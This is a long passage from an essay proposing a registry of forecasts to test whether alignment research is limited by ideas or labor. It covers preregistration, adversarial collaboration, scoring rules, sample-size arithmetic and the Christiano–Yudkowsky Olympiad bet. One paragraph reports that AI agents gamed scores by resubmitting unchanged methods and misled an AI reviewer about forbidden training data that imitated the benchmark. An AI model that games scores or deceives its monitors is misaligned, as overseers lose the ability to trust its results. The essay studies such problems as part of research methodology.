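The percentages in the two comparisons aren't directly comparable, because van den Akker and colleagues counted many results per paper instead of only the first hypothesis. They also cite a study by Schäfer and Schwarz that combined registered reports with ordinary preregistrations and found 64 percent positive results, against 79 percent in papers without a plan. Much of the benefit of registered reports probably comes from the promise to publish. A registry of alignment forecasts and the project's team should therefore both commit to publishing the result, including a result of "no method passed", before the funder adds anything to the project.

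Many researchers also don't do what they registered. In two of the 27 studies that Claesen and colleagues could check, the researchers followed their plan completely. In one, they departed from it but disclosed every change. In the other 24, they made at least one change that they didn't fully disclose. Thirteen studies had undisclosed changes to the analysis, and 12 had undisclosed changes to the rules for excluding participants. All 27 came from papers with a journal badge for preregistration, but nobody had reviewed the plans.

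Some of these changes may have been harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and disclosed it. But readers can judge this only if they are told about the change. Later work suggests that the problem persists. *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, in which van den Akker and colleagues summarize research on 300 preregistered studies, reports inconsistencies in the measures, data collection, statistical models and standards for drawing conclusions. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four of the papers checked, or 28 percent, had kept to the plan or disclosed every change.

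Claesen and colleagues had to do a lot of work to check papers against their plans, partly because authors changed their wording between the two. "Racial prejudice" in a plan might become "racial bias" in the paper, and the checkers had to work out whether this was a different measure. A registry could make the comparison easier by having teams report each result on the original form, next to the entry it refers to. Somebody outside the team should then compare the results with the entries before they go into the record.

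### When the research changes course

Many alignment researchers would object that exploratory work can't follow a plan. A team that discovers its premise is false should try something else, and a team looking for a missing idea can't say in advance what that idea will be. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* adds that strictly following a plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis.

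The objection is valid against registering methods, but forecasts can be registered without fixing the method. In the specimen, the agents may change their approach every hour. The registration fixes only what they receive, how the judge will measure success, and what each side expects. The forecasters were supposed to account for the possibility that the team would abandon its plan and find a better idea.

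Sometimes the measure or the addition has to change, for example because a company withdraws the model or a hidden test turns out to contain errors. Hofman and colleagues' procedure for machine learning allows for such changes. Before training any model, researchers fill in a form stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the simpler methods they will compare with. They then train and adjust models as they like. Before running the final test, they fill in a second form, where they describe the finished model, state whether they have already seen the test data, and record any changes since the first form under "plan adjustments".

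Hofman and colleagues tried the procedure on six PhD students, who had 90 minutes each to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. One student used the adjustments field to add a detail about the measure of success. Another had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the average. This student later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan because the instructions did not allow changes to completed forms. When the researchers asked the students what they would do after a disappointing test score, half described steps that reused the test data. Doing this without reporting it would have made the final score look better than it should. Six short sessions are enough to show that people can use the forms, but not how much the forms improve research.

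A registry of forecasts could use the same two stages. The team would complete the first form before it receives the extra staff or compute, and the second after it has picked the method it wants to submit but before the hidden test. The registry would record the date and reason for any change in between and keep the original entry visible. Where possible, it should also report the result with and without the change. Van den Akker and colleagues did this in their own preregistered study when they decided to leave out hypotheses that predicted no effect. They explained why and also reported the result of the original analysis, which was almost the same. If a change makes the original question unanswerable, the forecasters can submit new forecasts, but the old ones should stay in the record.

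Some evidence suggests that registration doesn't make research less creative. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigor and about the same for novelty and creativity. Those papers mostly tested existing hypotheses, though, so the study provides little evidence about how registration affects the search for new ones.

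AI researchers have little experience with preregistration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) note in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues don't require it. NeurIPS held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

### Frozen descriptions of 1,601 methods

The best working example in alignment research comes from the August experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents had to write a "mini-paper" about each method before trying it. Each mini-paper had to explain why the failure occurs and why the method should help, cite at least five earlier works, and give the training objective, data and settings. The system then froze the text under a permanent identifier and attached it unchanged to the result. The agents produced 1,601 methods under this rule, far too many for people to inspect by rerunning each one.

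Freezing the text could not by itself stop the agents from describing one method and running another, so a second AI system compared each mini-paper with the code. It rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the mini-paper omitted something a reader would need to repeat the work. Any edit to the code required new approval, and the scoring program scored only approved versions. This system was designed to block departures from the plan before there was a result, whereas Claesen and colleagues could only look for them after publication. Human teams don't submit most of their work to a program that can reject it, but a registry that runs its own hidden test could at least withhold a method's score until the second form is complete.

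The rules for the mini-papers forbade agents from claiming an outcome. In an example about sycophancy, the authors expect the training to carry over to new questions but do not say how well. A registry would have to reverse this rule, ask for a median and a range, and hide these forecasts from the agents who do the work. Hiding them may be fairly easy, because the agents began each attempt in a new session and remembered earlier ones mainly through a file of notes. The registry could keep the forecasts out of that file and off the agents' shared forum.

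Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict whether a method will work, so that researchers can save expensive experiments for the most promising methods. A large collection of dated forecasts with their results would also show whether such a model predicts better than the agents do.

The system didn't stop all cheating. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent, because their monitors caught cheating in them, and the monitors may have missed others. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The score can then be misleading even if the mini-paper is accurate, because the method has had several chances. A registration therefore has to fix the number of attempts as well as the method. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, for example by describing training data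 that imitated the benchmark as a generic pattern.

### Rivals who agreed on a test beforehand

Scientists who study consciousness have already tried to make rival camps commit to predictions in advance. The Cogitate consortium, which included neutral scientists and supporters of two rival theories, tested the theories against each other. *Global neuronal workspace theory* holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an important role. *Integrated information theory* ties consciousness to how much a system integrates information as a whole, and its supporters expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly in the back of the brain.

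Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions*. Its authors included Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who created the rival integrated information theory. The two sides and the neutral researchers agreed on the experiments, on where the theories' predictions differed, and on how to interpret the possible outcomes. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* recounts that they also agreed on what would count as passing and failing. Independent laboratories then measured brain activity in 256 people, using three methods.

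The results, which Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported in *Nature*, were a problem for both theories. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image disappeared, but the researchers didn't find one. Integrated information theory predicted that areas in the back of the brain would stay synchronized while a person was looking at an image, but the researchers didn't find that either.

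Supporters of workspace theory couldn't plausibly blame the missing burst on insensitive instruments, because the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when the image appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when it disappeared. An alignment trial needs a similar check. If quadrupling a team doesn't improve its score on a hidden test, the labor side may say the test couldn't have detected an improvement. To answer this, the registry could register the score that a method already known to work should get, and run the test on that method too.

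Neither camp gave up its theory. The consortium declined to name a winner and held that the failed predictions weakened the theories but did not refute them. Supporters of workspace theory published their own interpretation of the data. Supporters of integrated information theory argued that the results confirmed two of their three registered predictions, as well as their broader claim that the back of the brain is sufficient for consciousness. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* reports that relations between the camps hit a low point in 2023, after the first results came out.

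So agreeing in advance doesn't guarantee agreement afterwards. It did stop supporters from denying that they had predicted the burst or the synchronization. But both theories made several predictions, and their supporters could still decide later which ones mattered most. The same could happen in a registry with a dozen alignment projects, where each side might dismiss its failed forecasts as minor. Each side should therefore state in advance which projects it considers the most important tests of its view.

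The camps have at least continued to work together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes another planned test of the same theories, in monkeys and mice. Its authors again include Tononi, along with Lionel Naccache, who helped develop workspace theory.

### Who might run it

The forecasting platform Metaculus once seemed likely to do something similar for alignment. A member of its team wrote in an online discussion that Metaculus was setting up an AI forecasting research program. Part of the program would predict how many resources different approaches to alignment would receive and what impact they would have, and the writer asked alignment researchers how to do this. Metaculus doesn't appear to have published such forecasts, and it is unclear whether it dropped the plan or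 absorbed it into other work. Its later series of conditional questions about AI concerns the risk of human extinction, not what a given alignment approach would achieve with more money or staff.

The Social Science Prediction Platform is closer to what a registry needs because it already collects forecasts of experimental results. To adapt it to alignment, its operators would have to recruit researchers from both sides of the dispute, keep some forecasts sealed, and persuade funders to announce an addition before they make it.

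## Scoring the forecasts and deciding what the result shows

When a project ends, comparing the result with the forecasts can show who forecasts well and which claim the result supports. The people who forecast well may not be the ones whose claim the result supports.

### Three scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and a result into a penalty, so a lower score is better. The rule should be *proper*, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they believe. The absolute difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) isn't a proper score. Someone who thinks a team has a 70 percent chance of passing a hidden test expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 if they report 70 percent, but only 0.30 if they report 100 percent.

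The *Brier score* removes this incentive by squaring the error. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

The 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the team passes and 0.49 if it fails, for an expected score of 0.21. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.30. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses an older form that adds the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score. A registry should therefore state which form it uses.

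The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under this rule, the 70 percent forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the team passes and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it fails. If the team fails, a 99 percent forecast scores 4.6 and a 100 percent forecast scores infinity. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) mentions an old criticism of this rule, that the score has no upper limit and changes a lot when a forecast changes slightly. A registry can limit both problems by accepting only probabilities between 1 and 99 percent.

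*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reports that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. It also notes that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For example, if nine of ten teams pass, a forecaster who gave every team a 99.9 percent chance of passing has an average Brier score of 0.10, which is better than the 0.13 of a forecaster who gave every team 70 percent. But the first forecaster's average logarithmic score is 0.69, which is worse than the second's 0.44. The registration should therefore name the scoring rule.

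Forecasts of how long a project will take need a third rule, the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the project will take x months or less, y is the number of months it took, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the project had finished by month x and 0 if it hadn't. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for the question "Will it be finished by month x?" over every possible x. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to 3 months and 5 months, and the project takes 6. From month 3 to month 5, the forecast probability that it has finished is 50 percent, which adds 0.5² × 2 = 0.5. From month 5 to month 6, the probability is 100 percent, which adds 1² × 1 = 1 and brings the CRPS to 1.5 months.

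Forecasters in a registry would give only a median and an 80 percent range, so the registry has to fit a curve to these numbers. A log-normal curve is a reasonable choice because a project's duration can't be negative but can overrun by years. *Log-normal distribution based EMOS models for probabilistic wind speed forecasting* (2014) gives a formula for the CRPS of this curve, and *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes free software that calculates it. A simpler option is the interval score that Ning and colleagues used. For an 80 percent range, it is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. A range of 2 to 8 months scores 6 if the project takes 7 months, and 6 + 10 × 1 = 16 if it takes 9.

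Scoring errors in months gives long projects too much influence. Ning and colleagues had a similar problem with a dataset on Brazilian houses, which was one of 24 tasks but produced 37 percent of the total error. Their forecasts were somewhat better than always predicting no change, but only when that task was excluded. A registry can avoid this by scoring the logarithm of the duration, so that taking twice as long as forecast counts the same for a 2-month project as for a 2-year one.

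### A good forecaster can hold the wrong view

Suppose an idea-side forecaster expects a project to take 7 months with its present team and 6 with a team four times as large. The larger team finishes in 6 months, so the forecaster gets an excellent score. But a similar project that received no extra staff takes 20 months. The extra staff seem to have cut the time by 70 percent, an effort elasticity (λ) of 0.87, whereas the forecaster's figures imply 0.11. The forecaster got the date right only because they underestimated both how long the present team would take and how much extra staff would help, and the two errors cancelled out.

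A good record on some questions may also reveal little about a person's broader views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had resolved by the time of the analysis. The correlations between people's accuracy on those 38 questions and their views on the long-term risks were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. If a registry were full of such questions, it would be hard to identify good forecasters from the results, and harder to identify good theories.

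The logarithmic score connects the two purposes. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that for independent events, adding up someone's logarithmic scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities they gave to everything that happened. The difference between two sides' totals is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one side gave to the whole set of results divided by the probability the other side gave. The Brier score and the CRPS can't be interpreted this way. They are fine for choosing next year's forecasters, but a registry should use the likelihood ratio to compare the claims.

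### What one project shows

In the earlier example, a project that would take 12 months with its present effort gets four times as much effort. The labor side, with λ at 0.8, forecasts a median of 4.0 months, and the idea side, with λ at 0.1, forecasts a median of 10.4. If both forecasts are log-normal with a log-scale standard deviation, s, of 0.5, the 80 percent ranges are 2.1 to 7.6 months for the labor side and 5.5 to 19.7 months for the idea side.

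The project finishes in 6 months. The first step is to measure how far this is from each median, in units of s:

Labor side: (ln 6 − ln 4.0) ÷ 0.5 = 0.81

Idea side: (ln 6 − ln 10.4) ÷ 0.5 = −1.10

Likelihood ratio = e^((1.10² − 0.81²)/2) ≈ 1.3

Someone who thought the two claims equally likely should now give the labor-limited claim 57 percent. The labor side's forecast was closer, with a median 2 months from the result against 4.4 for the idea side, and a CRPS of 1.1 months against 2.9. The update is still small because the two sides gave similar probabilities to a result near 6 months, about 9.6 percent per month for the labor side and 7.3 percent for the idea side. The two probabilities are equal at about 6.4 months, so this result only slightly favors the labor side.

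The table shows the likelihood ratio for other results, and for forecasts twice as uncertain.

| Time taken | If s = 0.5 | If s = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 19 to 1 for labor | 2.1 to 1 for labor |
| 4 months | 6 to 1 for labor | 1.6 to 1 for labor |
| 6 months | 1.3 to 1 for labor | 1.1 to 1 for labor |
| 8 months | 2.3 to 1 for ideas | 1.2 to 1 for ideas |
| 12 months | 11 to 1 for ideas | 1.8 to 1 for ideas |

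An extreme result can strongly favor one side even when both sides thought it unlikely. If s is 0.5 and the project takes 30 months, the ratio favors the idea side by more than 300 to 1, but the idea side gave only about a 2 percent chance to the project taking that long. When a result badly surprises both sides, the most likely explanation may be something neither of them proposed, such as the team breaking up. The registry should flag any result outside both sides' 80 percent ranges and not let it decide the comparison alone.

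### How many projects it takes

Research is hard enough to predict that an s of 1.0 may be more realistic. The labor side's 80 percent range then runs from 1.1 to 14.4 months, and no plausible result from a single project will persuade anybody. To calculate how many projects would, let d be the distance between the two medians on the log scale:

d = (0.8 − 0.1) × ln 4 = 0.970

If t is the time a project takes and m is the point halfway between the two log medians, one project gives

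ln(likelihood ratio) = (d/s²) × (m − ln t)

If the labor side is right, ln t is on average d/2 below m, so the expected value is d²/(2s²), or 0.471 when s is 1.0. The expected value is the same for the idea side if it is right. These values add across independent projects. Evidence of 20 to 1, which would move someone from 50 to 95 percent, requires a total of ln 20, or 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.471 gives 6.4, so the registry needs about 7 projects.

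That figure assumes forecasters already know the typical duration, which they rarely do. If the registry must estimate it from a single comparison project for each expanded one, luck affects both durations, so the variance doubles. The expected evidence per pair then falls to 0.235, and the registry needs about 13 pairs, or 26 projects.

Even then, the evidence would reach 20 to 1 only on average. With 7 projects and known baselines, there is about a 55 percent chance of reaching 20 to 1 in favor of the correct side, and a 10 percent chance that the evidence will favor the wrong side. An 80 percent chance of reaching 20 to 1 would require about 13 projects with known baselines, or 25 pairs.

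These calculations also assume that the projects' errors are independent, but a new AI model, for example, could speed up every project at once. If the errors on any two projects have a correlation of 0.2, an unlimited number of projects provides no more evidence than five independent ones, or about 10 to 1. Comparison projects remove the effect of a shock that hits both groups equally, which is a good reason to include them even though they add noise.

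The least realistic assumption is probably that λ is either 0.8 or 0.1. Forecasters tend to overestimate effects, as DellaVigna and Vivalt found in social science. If the labor side also overestimates and λ is really 0.4, the test will slightly favor the idea side, because 0.4 is closer to 0.1 than to 0.8. Yet the extra effort would reduce the time needed by 43 percent, compared with the 13 percent the idea side expected. The registry should therefore publish its estimate of λ next to the likelihood ratio.

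### Projects that miss the deadline

A registry that leaves out unfinished projects will make extra effort look more useful than it is. Suppose the idea side is right, s is 1.0, and the registry closes after 12 months. About 56 percent of the expanded projects will have finished, with a median completion time of 5.8 months. That is on the labor side of the break-even point, although the true median for all the expanded projects is 10.4 months.

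If a project is unfinished after 12 months, the registry can still score the forecasts by using the probability each side gave to its taking longer than that. With s at 1.0, the labor side gave this a 13.6 percent chance and the idea side gave it 44.3 percent. The likelihood ratio is 44.3 ÷ 13.6, or about 3.3 to 1 for the idea side. This is stronger evidence than if the project had finished after exactly 12 months, because an unfinished project might take several years.

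A cruder solution is to record unfinished projects as taking 12 months. This doesn't affect the median as long as more than half of the projects finish, but it makes the average too low.

Scoring should also depend on why a project stopped. If a company withdraws the AI model in month 5, for reasons unrelated to the project, the registry should record only that the project takes more than 5 months. But if the team gives up in month 5 because it has run out of ideas, the registry should count the project as unfinished at month 12. Otherwise teams could make their side's forecast look better by abandoning hopeless projects early. The registration should list the acceptable reasons for stopping, and somebody outside the team should decide which one applies.

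Projects that never use their extra resources raise a similar problem. Ning and colleagues faced a version of it when they tested AI-written explanations, because the software that was supposed to condense each explanation into a card left 78 of 144 cards empty. They kept all 144 cases in the main analysis and reported how many cards had content. A registry should likewise keep every project in the group to which the lottery assigned it, even if the team couldn't hire anyone. The comparison then measures the effect of offering a grant. A separate estimate for the teams that did hire is also worth publishing, but those teams may have been better organized from the start.

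### When a forecast fails

If the labor side forecasts 4 months for a project, it may still be unfinished after 12 for reasons other than a missing idea. With s at 1.0, bad luck alone would cause this 13.6 percent of the time even if the forecast was sound. There are at least three other explanations, and the registration can address some better than others.

| Other explanation | What to register beforehand | How far this rules it out |
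|---|---|---|
| The team was poor | A short, already solved problem that every team must pass before the lottery | Partly. It excludes weak teams, but a good team may still be wrong for this problem. |
| The resource was the wrong one | What the team is short of, and the least it must use for the trial to count | Mostly, if someone logs what the team used |
| The measure was insensitive | The scores that a method known to work and a useless one should get on the hidden test | Mostly, for improvements as large as the known method's |

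When a project fails, a poor team is the hardest explanation to rule out. Random assignment rules it out only when there are many projects. With one or two, people who think labor is the limit can say that a better team would have succeeded, and they may be right.

The second explanation would apply if a funder added people to a team that was waiting for graphics processors, or added agents that left most of their budget unspent. Either result would tell us something about that grant but little about whether labor helps. The labor side should therefore have to approve the addition in advance, including the kind of people and how much compute they will get. If it approves and the team uses what was added, it can't object later that the funder provided the wrong resources.

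Ning and colleagues show how to check for an insensitive measure. The agents' explanations didn't clearly improve forecasts, but the forecasting model might have been ignoring explanations altogether. To test this, they gave the model a true clue they had written themselves for each of 40 tasks, and its average error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points. A false clue raised the error to 8.2. The model could evidently use a helpful explanation, which made the weak result for the agents' explanations more informative.

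The idea side's forecast can also fail for unrelated reasons. If it forecasts 10.4 months and the project takes 3, the problem may have been easier than anyone thought, or one of the new people may have happened to bring the missing idea. A comparison project helps test the first explanation, but testing the second requires a record of who proposed what.

Sometimes the right verdict is "inconclusive". Ning and colleagues fixed their decision rule before seeing the results of their first study, and under that rule the results were inconclusive. A registry could likewise declare in advance that it will treat any total below, say, 5 to 1 as inconclusive.

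### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

A bet between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how little evidence one question can provide about a broad theory, even when both sides state probabilities in advance. Christiano expected AI progress to be fairly continuous, while Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and sudden jumps were more likely. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 8 and 16.

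Yudkowsky won, as Christiano confirmed. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's system solved five of the six problems in July 2025, within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI announced an equally good result.

The likelihood ratio is 0.16 ÷ 0.08, or 2 to 1 for Yudkowsky. If no AI had won gold, it would have been 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1 for Christiano. So a person who began with even odds between the two theories should move to at most 67 percent for Yudkowsky's. Neither man forecast the event well. Yudkowsky's Brier score was 0.71 and Christiano's was 0.85, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the outcome an 8.6 percent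 chance and superforecasters gave it 2.3 percent. The same calculation favors Yudkowsky over the superforecasters by about 7 to 1, though they weren't defending a rival theory of AI progress.

Even 2 to 1 is probably too much, because the forecasts depended on more than the theories. Before the result, Christiano wrote that the bet mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on whether one can extrapolate trends, or on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page for bets on the same question, he recalls first thinking that gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without any news about AI. One reader of his post suggested counting a win for Yudkowsky as 1.05 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.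 Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, since neither of them had thought about the question very carefully.

The score also depended on how the question was worded. Yudkowsky at one point referred to the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano says he would have given about 10 percent if companies had been allowed to try the 2025 problems until December. The same result would then have favored Yudkowsky by 1.6 to 1.

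The 2025 Olympiad was also an insensitive measure. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. A system moderately better at mathematics would probably have got the same score. Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which by his definition was the sixth in 2025. Neither company's system solved it, so Christiano would have won if they had bet on that problem.

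Bets of this kind provide evidence very slowly. If Yudkowsky's 16 percent was right, the expected log likelihood ratio per bet is

0.16 × ln(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × ln(0.84/0.92) = 0.034

and it would take about 87 independent bets to expect evidence of 20 to 1. If Christiano's 8 percent was right, it would take about 106. The alignment example needs far fewer projects because the two sides' forecasts are much further apart. Christiano himself wished for a larger portfolio of bets, but he and Yudkowsky had struggled to find even one clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

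### An estimate for each agenda

The claims that alignment research lacks ideas or labor are about as broad as the theories behind the Olympiad bet. A registry will be more informative if it estimates λ separately for each research agenda, meaning a group of projects that share a problem and similar methods. An average over interpretability and theory doesn't help a funder decide which kind of researcher to hire.

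To estimate λ for an agenda, the registry calculates it for each pair of projects and averages the results. For example, if three projects with four times the effort of their comparison projects take 6, 5 and 9 months, and the comparison projects take 12, 15 and 9 months respectively, the values of λ are 0.50, 0.79 and 0, and their average is 0.43. Pairs with an unfinished project need a statistical model that uses each project's minimum duration.

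A report might look like the example below, which uses invented numbers. The intervals assume an s of 1.0 for the human teams and 0.3 for the agents, whose runs an experimenter can repeat from identical files.

| Agenda | Pairs | λ (95 percent interval) | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents reducing known kinds of misbehavior | 12 | 0.75 (0.58 to 0.92) | More agents save a lot of time |
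| Human teams working on interpretability | 6 | 0.40 (−0.42 to 1.22) | Neither side yet |
| Human teams working on theory | 3 | 0.10 (−1.05 to 1.25) | Neither side yet |

The usual way to combine these rows into one verdict is to weight each by its precision, which gives a λ of 0.72 and puts 94 percent of the weight on the first row. A headline saying that alignment research is labor-limited would therefore be based almost entirely on the results for the agents, not the theorists.

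The registry should assign each project to an agenda before it starts. Otherwise, someone could regroup the projects afterwards until one group showed a clear effect. The registry should also publish the results for all the agendas together, including those that show no clear effect. If extra labor does nothing in any of ten agendas, the chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level is still 40 percent.

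Separate estimates for each agenda need more data. Estimating λ to within 0.2 takes about 100 pairs of projects for an agenda with an s of 1.0, but nine for one with an s of 0.3. The first precise estimates will therefore probably come from benchmark problems that agents can attempt repeatedly. For theory, the registry may have to report a very wide interval for years, and it shouldn't substitute the estimate from the agents.
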